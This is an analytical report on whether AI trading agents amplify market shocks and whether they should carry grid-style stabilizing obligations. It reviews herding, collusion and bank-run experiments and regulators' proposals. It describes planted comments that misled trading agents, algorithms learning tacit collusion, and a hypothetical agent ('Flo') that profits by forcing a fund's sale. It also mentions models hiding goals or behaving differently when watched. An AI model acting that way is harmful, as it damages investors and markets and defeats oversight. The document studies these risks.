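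Several clauses address earlier failures. A center may not disconnect on the basis of an instantaneous frequency measurement, the kind of error that shut down solar farms in California. It also may not disconnect just because it has counted a certain number of dips. If its equipment makes counting unavoidable, the center must be able to withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would cover the Virginia sequence of six in 82. The longest of those dips lasted 0.066 seconds and the deepest took the voltage to 25% of normal, so the Texas rule would have required the centers to stay connected.

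A center that fails to ride through a disturbance has 90 days to report the cause, another 90 to submit a plan, and normally 180 more to carry it out. It does not face an immediate fine. If ERCOT sees an imminent risk to the grid, it can order the center to disconnect until the center can comply. Many older sites are exempt, including those already operating by 14 November 2025, although ERCOT may ask them to reduce their consumption at times.

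The objections were about cost and legal authority. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents crypto miners, estimated that dedicated batteries would cost more than $1.6 million per MW, or $160 million for a 100 MW site. The council had an interest in a high estimate, and the rule does not require batteries. Industrial customers and data center companies argued that ERCOT could regulate participants in its wholesale market but not businesses that only buy electricity. The SEC's dealer rule had failed on a similar argument. Staff at the Texas utility commission replied that ERCOT could act under authority the commission had delegated to it. The commission approved the rule unanimously.

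National rules are less advanced. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit initial standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). In October, NERC's members approved a set of standards for computing sites of at least 50 MW on high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first phase of NERC's work covers computer models, studies and connection requirements, but not minimum ride-through times, which PJM expects in 2027.

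Regional operators have drafted their own limits. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) shows that PJM proposed giving data centers two seconds to recover after a voltage dip, as in Texas, while a draft from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, allowed one second.

### AI that controls demand

Ride-through rules require a data center to stay connected during a grid disturbance, but some centers also have a duty to shed load in an emergency. In July 2026 the Texas commission required a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm to be able to shed its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, Utility Dive reported. If necessary, a physical breaker must disconnect the center, so compliance doesn't depend on the center's software.

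Software can make such reductions less disruptive. In a 2025 field test in Phoenix, a system from Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or rescheduling jobs that could wait. The system chose how to deliver the reduction, but the grid's needs determined the timing. Companies that manage home batteries and electric cars also use machine-learning forecasts to decide when to charge them. Responding to a frequency disturbance is a different task, which a fixed rule in a battery's inverter can handle within a fraction of a second without an AI agent inventing its own response.

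### Why the obligation works better on a grid

A generator can calculate its duty from one local measurement and an agreed target. The NYSE's specialists, by contrast, had to judge how much buying was "practicable", and the case against Thomas Caterina over 53 seconds of trading took more than four years to resolve. PJM and Dominion presented preliminary findings 15 days after the July 2026 event. The Texas rule also defines most of its exceptions in numbers. For example, a data center may disconnect if the voltage stays below 35% for more than 0.15 seconds, and a recording at its connection point can show whether the voltage fell that low for that long.

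The response itself usually costs little. In the droop example, 10.7 MW for ten minutes is about 1.8 megawatt-hours, worth about $90 at $50 per megawatt-hour, and the plant can normally sell that energy. Once the frequency recovers, the plant returns to its earlier output with no position to unwind, whereas the market maker that bought from the pension fund was left with 900 shares that could lose value. Grid obligations become expensive when they require spare capacity or changes to old equipment, and regulators have allowed payment or granted exemptions for those requirements.

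Grid operators can also refuse to connect equipment until it passes a test. Every new generator in the area then carries the same duty, so none can undercut the others by avoiding it, and none can serve the same customers through a rival grid. Specialists, by contrast, lost business to firms on other exchanges that had no such duty. Data center developers can still avoid strict rules by building in a region with looser ones, which is a reason for national standards.

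Testing has not prevented surprises, though. Germany's inverters would have passed their tests, and operators were unprepared for the dip counters in Virginia. Grid rules improved mainly after failures, often years later. Learning this way was tolerable because most failures were small enough for operators to contain, though the Iberian blackout was too large.

### Where the comparison breaks down

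A frequency of 59.5 Hz is always wrong on a 60 Hz grid, but a share price that has fallen 5% may be right. Suppose an exchange copied the droop rule and required a market maker to buy shares in proportion to the price's fall from $100, up to 10,000 shares at $95. If a pension fund's sale pushes the price to $98, the market maker buys 4,000 shares at an average of $99 and makes $4,000 when the price returns to $100. If instead the company has lost its largest customer and its shares are now worth $95, the market maker buys all 10,000 at an average of $97.50 and loses $25,000.

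Informed traders would seek out a market maker that had to keep quoting, so it would suffer from adverse selection. Nobody can profit in the same way from a generator's droop response by knowing that the "true" frequency has changed.

If the exchange replaced the fixed $100 with a moving reference, such as the five-minute average that Limit Up-Limit Down uses, a steady fall of 1% a minute would defeat the duty, just as it avoids triggering a pause under that mechanism. The market maker would buy 5,000 shares in the first few minutes and then stop, because the gap between the price and the average would stop growing at about 2.5%. After half an hour, it would have lost at least $20 a share, or $100,000. Grid operators avoid this problem because they do not lower the target when frequency falls.

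## Whether AI agents amplify shocks

A stabilizing obligation is worth imposing only if AI agents would otherwise make disturbances larger. The main worry is herding, in which many traders or agents buy or sell together because they copy one another or respond alike to the same signal. When agents herd into selling, they push the price down and leave market makers with fewer buyers to resell to. There is hardly any data yet on how deployed agents trade as a group, so the evidence comes from experiments and simulations. Agents calmed the market in some and destabilized it in others, depending on their instructions and what information they shared.

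### A herding experiment with language models

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeats an experiment that two economists ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. Eight participants trade an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal, white suggesting 100 or blue suggesting 0, that is right 70% of the time. One participant trades in each period, the others see the trade, and a formula acting as the market maker adjusts the price.

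Before seeing their signal, participants state what they would do for each color it could be. After a run of purchases, participants who would buy regardless of the color are herding, and those who would sell regardless of the color are trading against the crowd.

Hansen and Lee gave these instructions to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In one version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following one's own signal is always best. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price adjusts slowly and herding is sometimes profitable. In that version, the models followed their own signals 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. The models ignored their signals and traded in one direction in fewer than 10% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals.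 When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

This apparently stabilizing behavior came from a mistake. In one round, the price had dropped to 15.52 after a run of sales, and two agents chose to buy whichever signal they received. One reasoned that even with a blue signal, the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it was worth 30. This ignored the information in the earlier sales. If the price accurately reflected those sales, the asset was worth only about 7 to a trader with a blue signal. The agent was supporting the price as a market maker does when it buys from better-informed sellers, and it could expect to lose money.

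The same mistake made the models miss profitable herding. Suppose two participants in a row have bought in the slow-price version. The price has risen only to about 58, but a trader who accounts for both purchases values the asset at about 69 even with a blue signal, and should buy. A model that uses only its own signal values the asset at 30 and sells.

In another version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was the best choice. In the slow-price game, herding was then optimal in 82% of decisions, and the models herded in 47%. Their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Telling the models only to act as professional traders who maximize their firm's profits changed their behavior little, although the paper's abstract describes the herding instructions as guiding the agents to maximize profit. A trading firm has good reason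 to teach its models when herding is profitable.

Another variation reversed the usual meaning of colors, making red the good signal and green the bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. A shock that changes what familiar signals mean could cause similar errors, though this result suggests that better models may make fewer.

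The experiment tests whether agents imitate each other, but it can't show how they behave when they all receive the same information, because a computer drew each trader's signal separately. Agents that read the same news can all sell at once even if they ignore each other.

### Shared reasoning and shared misinformation

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined this second kind of herding. They divide each agent's trade into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder that reflects everything else, such as a habit of following recent trends. If the remainders are unrelated, they mostly cancel out across a large group. If their average correlation is ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of the average across *N* agents is:

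(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as agents are added. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so ρ was just under one half. Averaging ten models reduces the variance to about 0.011, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 0.010. If the thousand models were unrelated, the variance would be about 0.00002.

Seven models were given the same 64 trading scenarios to see which behave alike, and the remainders were compared for each pair. Pairs with higher scores on general capability tests were more strongly correlated. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so one or two unusual models could strongly influence the result. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists other measurements that also showed strong correlation, including one in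 which ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

The harm from correlation depends on whether the shared judgment is right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed agents running on one of three models with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The agents saw a rough estimate of the true value. The more of the market they made up, the more closely the price followed the true value, because they all bought when the asset was too cheap and all sold when it was too expensive. When the value fell to 90, their joint selling brought the price down to match, and a duty to buy at that moment would have delayed the correction.

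The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's information in every round, all claiming that the estimate of true value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the true value has risen to 120 and the price is still 100. An agent that believes the comments thinks the asset is worth 96 or less, so it sells when it should buy. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Adding agents increased the error, since each new one read the same comments.

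This test was severe. The comments told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily models obey planted text. Every agent also saw all eight comments and had no other source to contradict them. The simulation shows how much damage a shared error can do, but it included only three models, too few to show that more capable models make shared errors more often.

### Agents built on one foundation model

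Many AI products rely on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies build on. In Nagaraj and Lee (2026), *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve economists, one of them a co-author of the herding paper, work out what this means for risk. In their basic model, each agent has ordinary losses that are independent of other agents' losses and average μ. With probability *p*, a fault in the shared model costs every agent a further *M*. They measure risk as the average loss in the worst 1 − τ of cases. As the number of agents grows, the risk per agent approaches:

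*Mp*/(1 − τ) + μ

Suppose ordinary losses average 1, a common fault adds 100 and has a 1% chance of occurring, and the measure is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The fault accounts for a fifth of those cases, so the measure is 100 × 0.01/0.05 + 1, or 21. Without a common fault it would be 1. Adding more agents does not lower the 21 if they all use the same model.

Agents that respond to each other make this worse. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of the average loss among the others, this multiplies every loss by 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 doubles the 21 to 42. Nagaraj and Lee also show that if λ rises under stress, losses rise and fall together even when every agent runs on a different model. They call the rise in λ a conjecture that no experiment has tested, and all their numbers are illustrative.

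The remedies Nagaraj and Lee find effective are structural. Regulators or firms can limit how many agents depend on one model, remove an agent's ability to take the most harmful actions, or separate agents into groups that do not react to the same conditions. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot replace these measures because it comes too late to stop an irreversible action. That argument is less relevant to trading, where a halt can interrupt a sell-off and buyers can return. Their result about common faults holds whether or not an action can be undone.

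Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, reached a different conclusion about what to fix. Kohli simulated AI agents that manage portfolios for many clients, using returns on 20 large US stocks from 1990 to 2022. The agents' opinions about stocks are worth a limited number of independent ones, however many clients there are:

effective number = 1/[(1 − *h*)(ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*)]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from each client's circumstances, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all AI providers. *H* measures how concentrated the providers are, and equals 1 if there is only one. Kohli sets *h* at 0.4, takes ρ as 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, and calculates an *H* of 0.66 from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had about 80% of the market. The result is 2.0, and it would rise only to 3.5 even with a very large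 number of equally sized providers.

In the simulation, automated risk rules caused the market-wide selling, not these shared opinions. An agent that rates a stock poorly sells it and buys another, so shared opinions crowd clients into the same stocks without taking much money out of the market. Under one of the risk rules, a volatility target, an agent reduces its holdings when prices swing more than the client can tolerate. If a client holds $60,000 in shares and measured volatility rises to twice the target, the agent sells $30,000 worth. Other agents respond to the same volatility by selling too, which pushes prices down and can raise volatility again.

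In the simplest version of this feedback, an initial fall grows to:

initial fall/(1 − κ)

The loop gain, κ, is the further fall that each 1% fall causes through automated selling. If κ is 0.5, a 2% fall becomes 4%, and if κ is 0.8, it becomes 10%. At 1 or above, the fall would never stop. In Kohli's full simulation, however, each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, so sell-offs stop on their own.

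Kohli measured the worst 1% of five-day price falls that the agents caused and tested several ways to reduce them. The table gives the results when agents manage 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider | No measurable change |
| Spreading each sale over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' daily trading when their combined orders are large | −35% |
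| Giving clients' risk rules different settings | −52% |
| Slower sales, trading limits and varied settings together | −63% |

Combining the three measures had no measurable cost for clients. Used alone, the trading limit applied on about 15% of days, but with the other two measures in place it was needed on fewer than 1%. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with all three measures in place. In 2008 they made the market's low slightly shallower, because they had sold earlier and were buying again by then.

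Varied settings work for the same reason as Germany's retrofit of its solar inverters, which stopped them all from switching off at the same frequency. Neither measure requires anyone to buy shares or supply power during a disturbance. When risk rules trigger selling, a duty to limit or stagger sales may therefore achieve much of what a stabilizing obligation is meant to achieve, without requiring a client to risk more capital.

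Kohli's results are compatible with those of Nagaraj and Lee. When Kohli simulated a false signal at a single provider, the market fell 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and 0.19% if it served 10%. Using different models protects against a fault in one of them, while using different risk rules protects against everyone selling at the same trigger. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) similarly argues that different models can still choose the same trades, and proposes penalizing the shared part of a portfolio after the model has run.

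The finding that more providers don't help depends on how Kohli built the agents. They follow fixed rules and are not language models, and their risk rules are separate from the foundation model that forms opinions about stocks. If a language model also decided whether to sell after a fall, its judgment would replace the separate risk rule, and a variety of models could matter more.

### Learned collusion and liquidity

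Agents can also weaken a market before any shock arrives. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators that learn to trade by reinforcement learning. The speculators have private information about an asset, other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price from the combined orders. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the speculators as Q-learning algorithms, a simple type that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action.

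Speculators who compete hard place large orders, which reveal their information through the price and reduce all speculators' profits. The algorithms learned to place smaller orders and earned more than they would have by competing, though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

This happened in two ways. In some markets, each algorithm kept its orders small because larger ones would lead the others to retaliate by trading aggressively. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of the field, the threat of retaliation works only when prices are not too efficient and the speculators' informational advantage is not too large. In other markets, the algorithms shared a flaw in how they learned. For example, if an algorithm loses money on a large order through bad luck, it may stop trying large orders, and others with the same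 learning method may do the same. This can happen even when prices are efficient.

Either way, prices can become less informative and the market less liquid, as Dou and colleagues state in an earlier draft. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that behavior without agreement or intent is not collusion. This objection to the word is fair and matters for legal liability, but the market loses the same liquidity whatever the behavior is called. With less liquidity, a large sale moves the price further. A duty to quote would not address the cause, because the algorithms that hold back are speculators, not market makers.

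### Bank runs and early commitment

The closest experimental test of a stabilizing obligation involves banks and lenders instead of stock markets. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, built a simulation called FRAIL and ran it with seven recent models, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each run, every agent used the same model. There were three games:

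- In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to keep their money in a bank that has little cash.
- In debt rollover, eight lenders decide whether to demand repayment or extend their loans to a borrower whose assets mature later.
- In crowdfunding, 15 investors decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs 14 units to start.

The bank and the borrower could meet all their obligations if everyone stayed. But participants could not communicate or make binding promises, and 77% of the bank-run games and 83% of the debt games failed. Crowdfunding failed only 23% of the time, since an investor who waits does not destroy anything.

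In a bank run, each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay, so leaving becomes more attractive as others leave, whereas in the herding experiment, selling makes the asset cheaper for the next buyer. This difference helps explain why agents behaved so differently in the two settings. An ordinary stock market is more like the herding experiment, but a market full of investors who have borrowed money can behave like a bank run, because each fall in price forces more of them to sell.

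Fu and colleagues then tested three ways for agents to commit themselves. The games' software enforced each commitment while it lasted. In the bank run they worked as follows:

- **Paid commitments.** The bank offers depositors extra money to stay for a set period. They can't withdraw during that time, and the bank pays the extra only if it survives.
- **Unpaid agreements.** The bank asks depositors to stay without extra pay. Those who sign can see how much money the agreement covers, and can leave after giving one round's notice. The bank may show others a certified total.
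- **Coalitions.** Depositors organize themselves. Members see one another's positions and can vote to show outsiders the total. They can leave after giving notice but cannot rejoin.

The table shows how often each game succeeded, out of 35 runs per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Bank survives | All debts are paid | Project starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
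| Unpaid agreements | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Commitments helped most when many agents made them early. Runs in which agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Part of this gap may reflect differences between models, since a model inclined to cooperate may both commit early and stay even without a commitment.

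The bank's finances may explain this more directly. When the bank runs out of cash, it has to sell assets for 0.85 that would pay 1.131 if it held them. With the study's figures, it can pay out about 8.5 of its 15 units of deposits before its remaining assets no longer cover what it owes. If depositors commit 6.5 units for the whole game without extra pay, everyone else can withdraw and the bank still survives. Coalitions committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round alone.

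Early commitments also changed the behavior of agents that had not made any. These agents put their chance of withdrawing at about 20% with coalitions, but the figure rose toward 53% without commitments. One Claude agent put its chance at 5%, citing the certified total of commitments and the absence of withdrawals. In the debt game, 26 of the 29 failures without commitments came before the borrower's first assets matured, so later commitments would have been too late to prevent them.

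Paid commitments did worst of the three in the bank run and the debt game. The promised payments added to the bank's debts and made it more likely to fail, so the bank offered few of them. This is weak evidence about paying market makers, because an exchange or a listed company that is not facing a run normally pays them.

Results also differed greatly between models. With coalitions, Claude Sonnet 5 went from succeeding in none of five bank runs to succeeding in all five, while the two GPT-5.6 models succeeded in one of ten. A voluntary scheme could therefore fail if many agents ran on a model that tends not to join or stay. FRAIL did not test a compulsory commitment, which a regulator would be more likely to impose.

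The experiment's instructions could also have encouraged the models to run, since they asked the models to simulate a depositor and reminded them that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk". The arrangements also gave agents more up-to-date information, so Fu and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from the commitments. The results still held when they made the games' finances easier or harder.

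The duty in the bank run is also easier to bear than a market maker's. A depositor who makes the commitment only has to leave money in the bank, much as a data center only has to stay connected during a voltage dip. The depositor loses nothing if enough others do the same. A market maker has to put more money at risk with each purchase, and it can lose money even if every other firm keeps its promise, because the fall in price may be justified.

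### How far simulated agents can stand for deployed ones

These studies are better evidence for how agents might amplify a shock than for how often they would or by how much. The models Hansen and Lee tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times. FRAIL used models available in September 2026, but with only five runs for each model and arrangement. A model in an experiment also has no money at stake, and its training data may include accounts of the original herding study or of famous bank runs.

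The simulated groups are more uniform than real ones because every agent in a FRAIL run had the same model and nearly the same instructions. Customers of a retail broker choose different models, give them different goals and have different amounts of money, which should make their agents less alike. But they read much of the same news, and many may ask for the same protection, such as selling after a 10% loss. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that agents can look diverse in normal times and still converge under stress if they interpret market data in similar ways. They present the effect on market stability as a hypothesis, but if they are right, a test on calm days would not detect this convergence.

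These experiments apply less to professional trading firms than to retail customers, because the firms don't let language models quote prices. The algorithms that Dou and colleagues studied are closer to the reinforcement learning some of these firms use, though much simpler.

The biggest gap in these studies is that none of their market makers can cancel its bids. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, the market maker always quotes a spread of 0.5%, however fast the price falls. In Hansen and Lee's game, a formula trades with everyone, and in Kohli's simulation another formula determines how far each order moves the price. The studies therefore can't show whether an AI market maker would leave sooner than a human one, or whether several would leave together, and the case for an obligation to keep quoting depends heavily on the answers.

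Data from deployed agents could help show whether they amplify shocks. Kohli proposes that brokers add up their clients' AI-driven trades and share only the totals, with a little random noise to protect privacy. A regulator could then estimate how many independent decision-makers the agents are equivalent to. In Kohli's simulations with 100,000 clients, the noise changed that estimate by a median of only 0.2%. By September 2026, more than 100,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for AI agents.

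## What regulators have proposed for AI agents

Financial regulators have responded to these risks mainly by monitoring how firms use AI agents and building simulations to study them. A few officials have also discussed emergency halts, or training agents in the rules against market abuse. No major regulator appears to have proposed requiring AI agents to buy when others are selling. Breeden, the Bank of England deputy governor, came closest in June 2026 by raising a question about the goals that developers give to agents.

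### Hall's two trading agents

The most detailed suggestions come from Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined two kinds of trading agent built on deep neural networks. He was describing a possible future, and thought trading firms were "rightly cautious" about such systems.

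The agent Hall called Val estimates what an asset is worth, buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. On ordinary days this makes prices more accurate. But a neural network's output can change abruptly after a tiny change in its input. In 2014 researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asked whether a small price change could turn a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. He also expected successful agents to draw money away from other strategies, until much of the market used similar models and borrowed more. This reminded him of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue.

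The agent he called Flo studies other traders, including which of them will soon have to sell. Flo can profit from a sudden shift in supply and demand, which would hurt Val. If developers reward Flo only for profit, it may learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and that it can destabilize them further. Suppose a fund has to sell a stock if the price falls to $95, and bad news has brought it down to $96. Flo sells 10,000 borrowed shares at an average of $95.50, which pushes the price to $95. The fund's forced sale takes the price to $90, and Flo buys the shares back at an average of $91, making $45,000. On most days no fund is close to such a limit, so this behavior could stay hidden until a shock arrived.

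Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein, whose simulations of learned collusion Hall cited, have since studied a related strategy. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), they have shown how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

Hall suggested that regulators or exchanges could require agents like Flo to have a "constitution" containing their rule book. In this method, which the AI company Anthropic described in 2022, a model checks its own output against written principles and is then trained to produce output that fits them. Hall wasn't sure that regulators needed to require this, because they already hold trading managers responsible for what their algorithms do. He expected each firm to adapt the rules to its own models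 and keep retraining them so that they did not forget the rules. He also wanted tests to distinguish an agent that values compliance from one that has only learned to avoid getting caught.

The rules Hall cited are the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) rules on market abuse, which are mostly prohibitions. An agent that followed them would not push the price to $95 to force the fund to sell, but it could still cancel all its bids. The same training could teach an agent a duty to act if the rule book contained one, but it would not make a vague duty clearer. The phrase "fair and orderly" gave the NYSE's specialists little guidance on how many shares to buy, and it would give a model no more.

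Hall also wanted stress tests to examine both the firm's solvency and an agent's reaction function, the rule that determines what it does in response to what it observes. Testers would search for hidden goals that could lead the agent to amplify a shock. They would have to search deliberately for the worst cases, because a neural network's responses may not change smoothly as a shock grows. An agent that buys after a 5% fall and after a 10% fall might still sell after a 7% fall. Testers would also have to repeat the tests, since an agent can forget what it learned or change in response to other agents. To detect an agent like Flo, they could run the same simulated shock with and without it. In the earlier example, the price might have stopped at $96 without Flo, but with Flo it fell to $90.

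Another of Hall's recommendations could work against this aim. He wanted every trading agent to have stop-loss limits, which force it to sell or stop trading after a certain loss, and a kill switch that lets a person shut it down. But he warned that similar stop-loss practices can cause many firms to sell at the same time. Giving agents different limits would make this less likely, as in Kohli's simulations, but any stop-loss limit would still conflict with a duty to keep buying.

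### From monitoring to simulation

In October 2025, Hall told a committee of MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, the journalist Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank's job was to monitor whether AI use was growing as expected and whether it had missed a risk. If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

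The MPs accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden disagreed in a letter the MPs published in April 2026, saying the Bank was testing AI risks through scenarios and simulations, with a focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

The main public example is *Project Logos* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, runs it through its innovation centers in London and the euro area, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners. Researchers are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. They will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and vary the conditions to see what makes the models' choices more alike. According to its summary sheet, the project will also examine amplification under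 stress and explore interventions that shape the agents' behavior, both of which bear on a stabilizing obligation. By early June, the BIS had only launched the project and had no results yet. It plans to produce a working prototype and a report.

Logos could show whether language models given the same news sell together more than rule-based managers do, and whether a change in instructions prevents it. It is less suited to testing whether an AI market maker would stop quoting, because portfolio managers mostly take liquidity.

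The number of agents in a simulation can also determine its result. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which randomly paired language models each picked a word from a shared list and earned a reward if they picked the same one. Some groups settled on a word that their members disfavored when choosing alone. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome was effectively certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand. Unlike trading, this game rewards agreement directly, so its results are weak evidence of which way a market would move. But they are a reason to doubt that a test with ten agents can predict the behavior of the more than 150,000 accounts that Robinhood's customers have opened for AI agents.

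By November 2026 Hall was more worried, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In 2024 he had mentioned lower liquidity as a result of collusion in a simulation, but now he treated the loss of liquidity as a danger in its own right. Market makers' obligations address this problem, whereas Hall's warning does not oblige anyone to supply liquidity.

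The FPC took a similar view two weeks later in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It wrote that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. The summary links these developments mainly to cyber and operational risks and to firms' dependence on the same technology providers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also examined how agents at different institutions could affect markets when they respond to similar information.

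### Public objectives in an agent's goals

In her June speech, Breeden said research could explore whether agents' "objective functions could incorporate public policy objectives". An objective function is the score that a system learns to maximize. For a trading agent, it is usually profit, perhaps with a deduction for risk. Breeden did not say which policy objectives she meant or how much they should count.

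A simple version would write a negative obligation into the agent's goals by deducting points for making a price fall worse. In the example with Flo, the trade earned $45,000 and deepened the fall from $96 to $90. If the objective function deducted $10,000 for each extra dollar of decline, the trade would score −$15,000 and the agent would learn to avoid it.

The same score could make an agent buy during a fall. Suppose that buying costs the firm an average of $20,000 and makes the fall $1.50 smaller. If the reward is $10,000 for each dollar by which the agent reduces the fall, buying scores −$5,000, so the agent doesn't buy. If the reward is $15,000 per dollar, buying scores $2,500, so it does. But the reward exists only in training, and the firm still loses an average of $20,000 in cash. Unless somebody compensates the firm, it has good reason to set the reward as low as the rules allow.

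Breeden also questioned whether existing rules, which apply regardless of the technology a firm uses, would remain sufficient. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to be involved in every action an agent takes, but said someone must still be accountable for the model, according to Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. She compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched. If she is right, regulators cannot rely on an agent's behavior in tests to show that it has adopted a public objective.

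### The Federal Reserve's concerns

Federal Reserve officials have discussed similar risks. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, warned that agents told to maximize profit might converge on "coordinated market manipulation", InvestmentNews reported. Governor Lisa Cook was more optimistic that November, saying in a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability. She also cited theoretical studies in which trading algorithms inadvertently learned to collude, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading*.

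Barr, by then a governor, returned to the subject in Milan on 16 November 2026 with *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year. He said that traders who rely on a few models with overlapping training data could respond to news in similar ways, and a shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt markets more widely. He added that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

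In a Federal Reserve survey published a few days earlier, 87% of respondents considered AI a salient risk to the financial system. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that they cited cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a possible fall in AI earnings. The figure is therefore poor evidence of concern about trading agents.

Barr's safeguards restrain agents. Now Finance's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* lists explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on agents, and constraints based on both rules and values. Some of these could still stabilize the system. Barr was worried that customers' agents would detect signs of trouble and empty bank accounts within minutes. Requiring agents to ask their owners before moving money would slow such a run. The same check would do less to stabilize a falling stock, because it doesn't provide a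 buyer for those who still want to sell.

### How few proposals require action

Other authorities have not gone further. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly, as Breeden noted. Such practices normally concern how a firm manages its own systems, and the board cannot make them binding. The FCA relies on its existing conduct rules and runs a consortium with the Bank of England in which experts discuss governance and accountability. ECB vice president Boris Vujčić spoke in November about AI funding, reliance on a few technology vendors and cyber threats, EconoTimes reported.

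The two failed US attempts to widen supervision, the SEC's dealer rule and the CFTC's Regulation AT, would not have required anyone to keep buying. The closest existing duty comes from the EU's market-making agreement, which can cover firms that use AI to quote prices, although EU lawmakers did not write it for AI agents.

The table sorts the main ideas from weakest to strongest.

| Type of measure | Who has raised it | What it would mean for AI agents | Status |
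|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Bank of England, Federal Reserve | Watch how firms use agents and whether their behavior is becoming more alike | Under way |
| Test | Hall, Breeden, BIS | Search for amplifying behavior in stress tests and simulated markets | Project Logos is under way; Hall's tests are a suggestion |
| Halt | Hall, Breeden | Shut down one agent, or limit trading across the market | Hall recommends firm-level switches; Breeden raised market-wide ones as a question |
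| Forbid harmful conduct | Hall, Barr | Train agents on the rule book and limit what they can do | Market abuse rules already apply to firms; the training is a suggestion |
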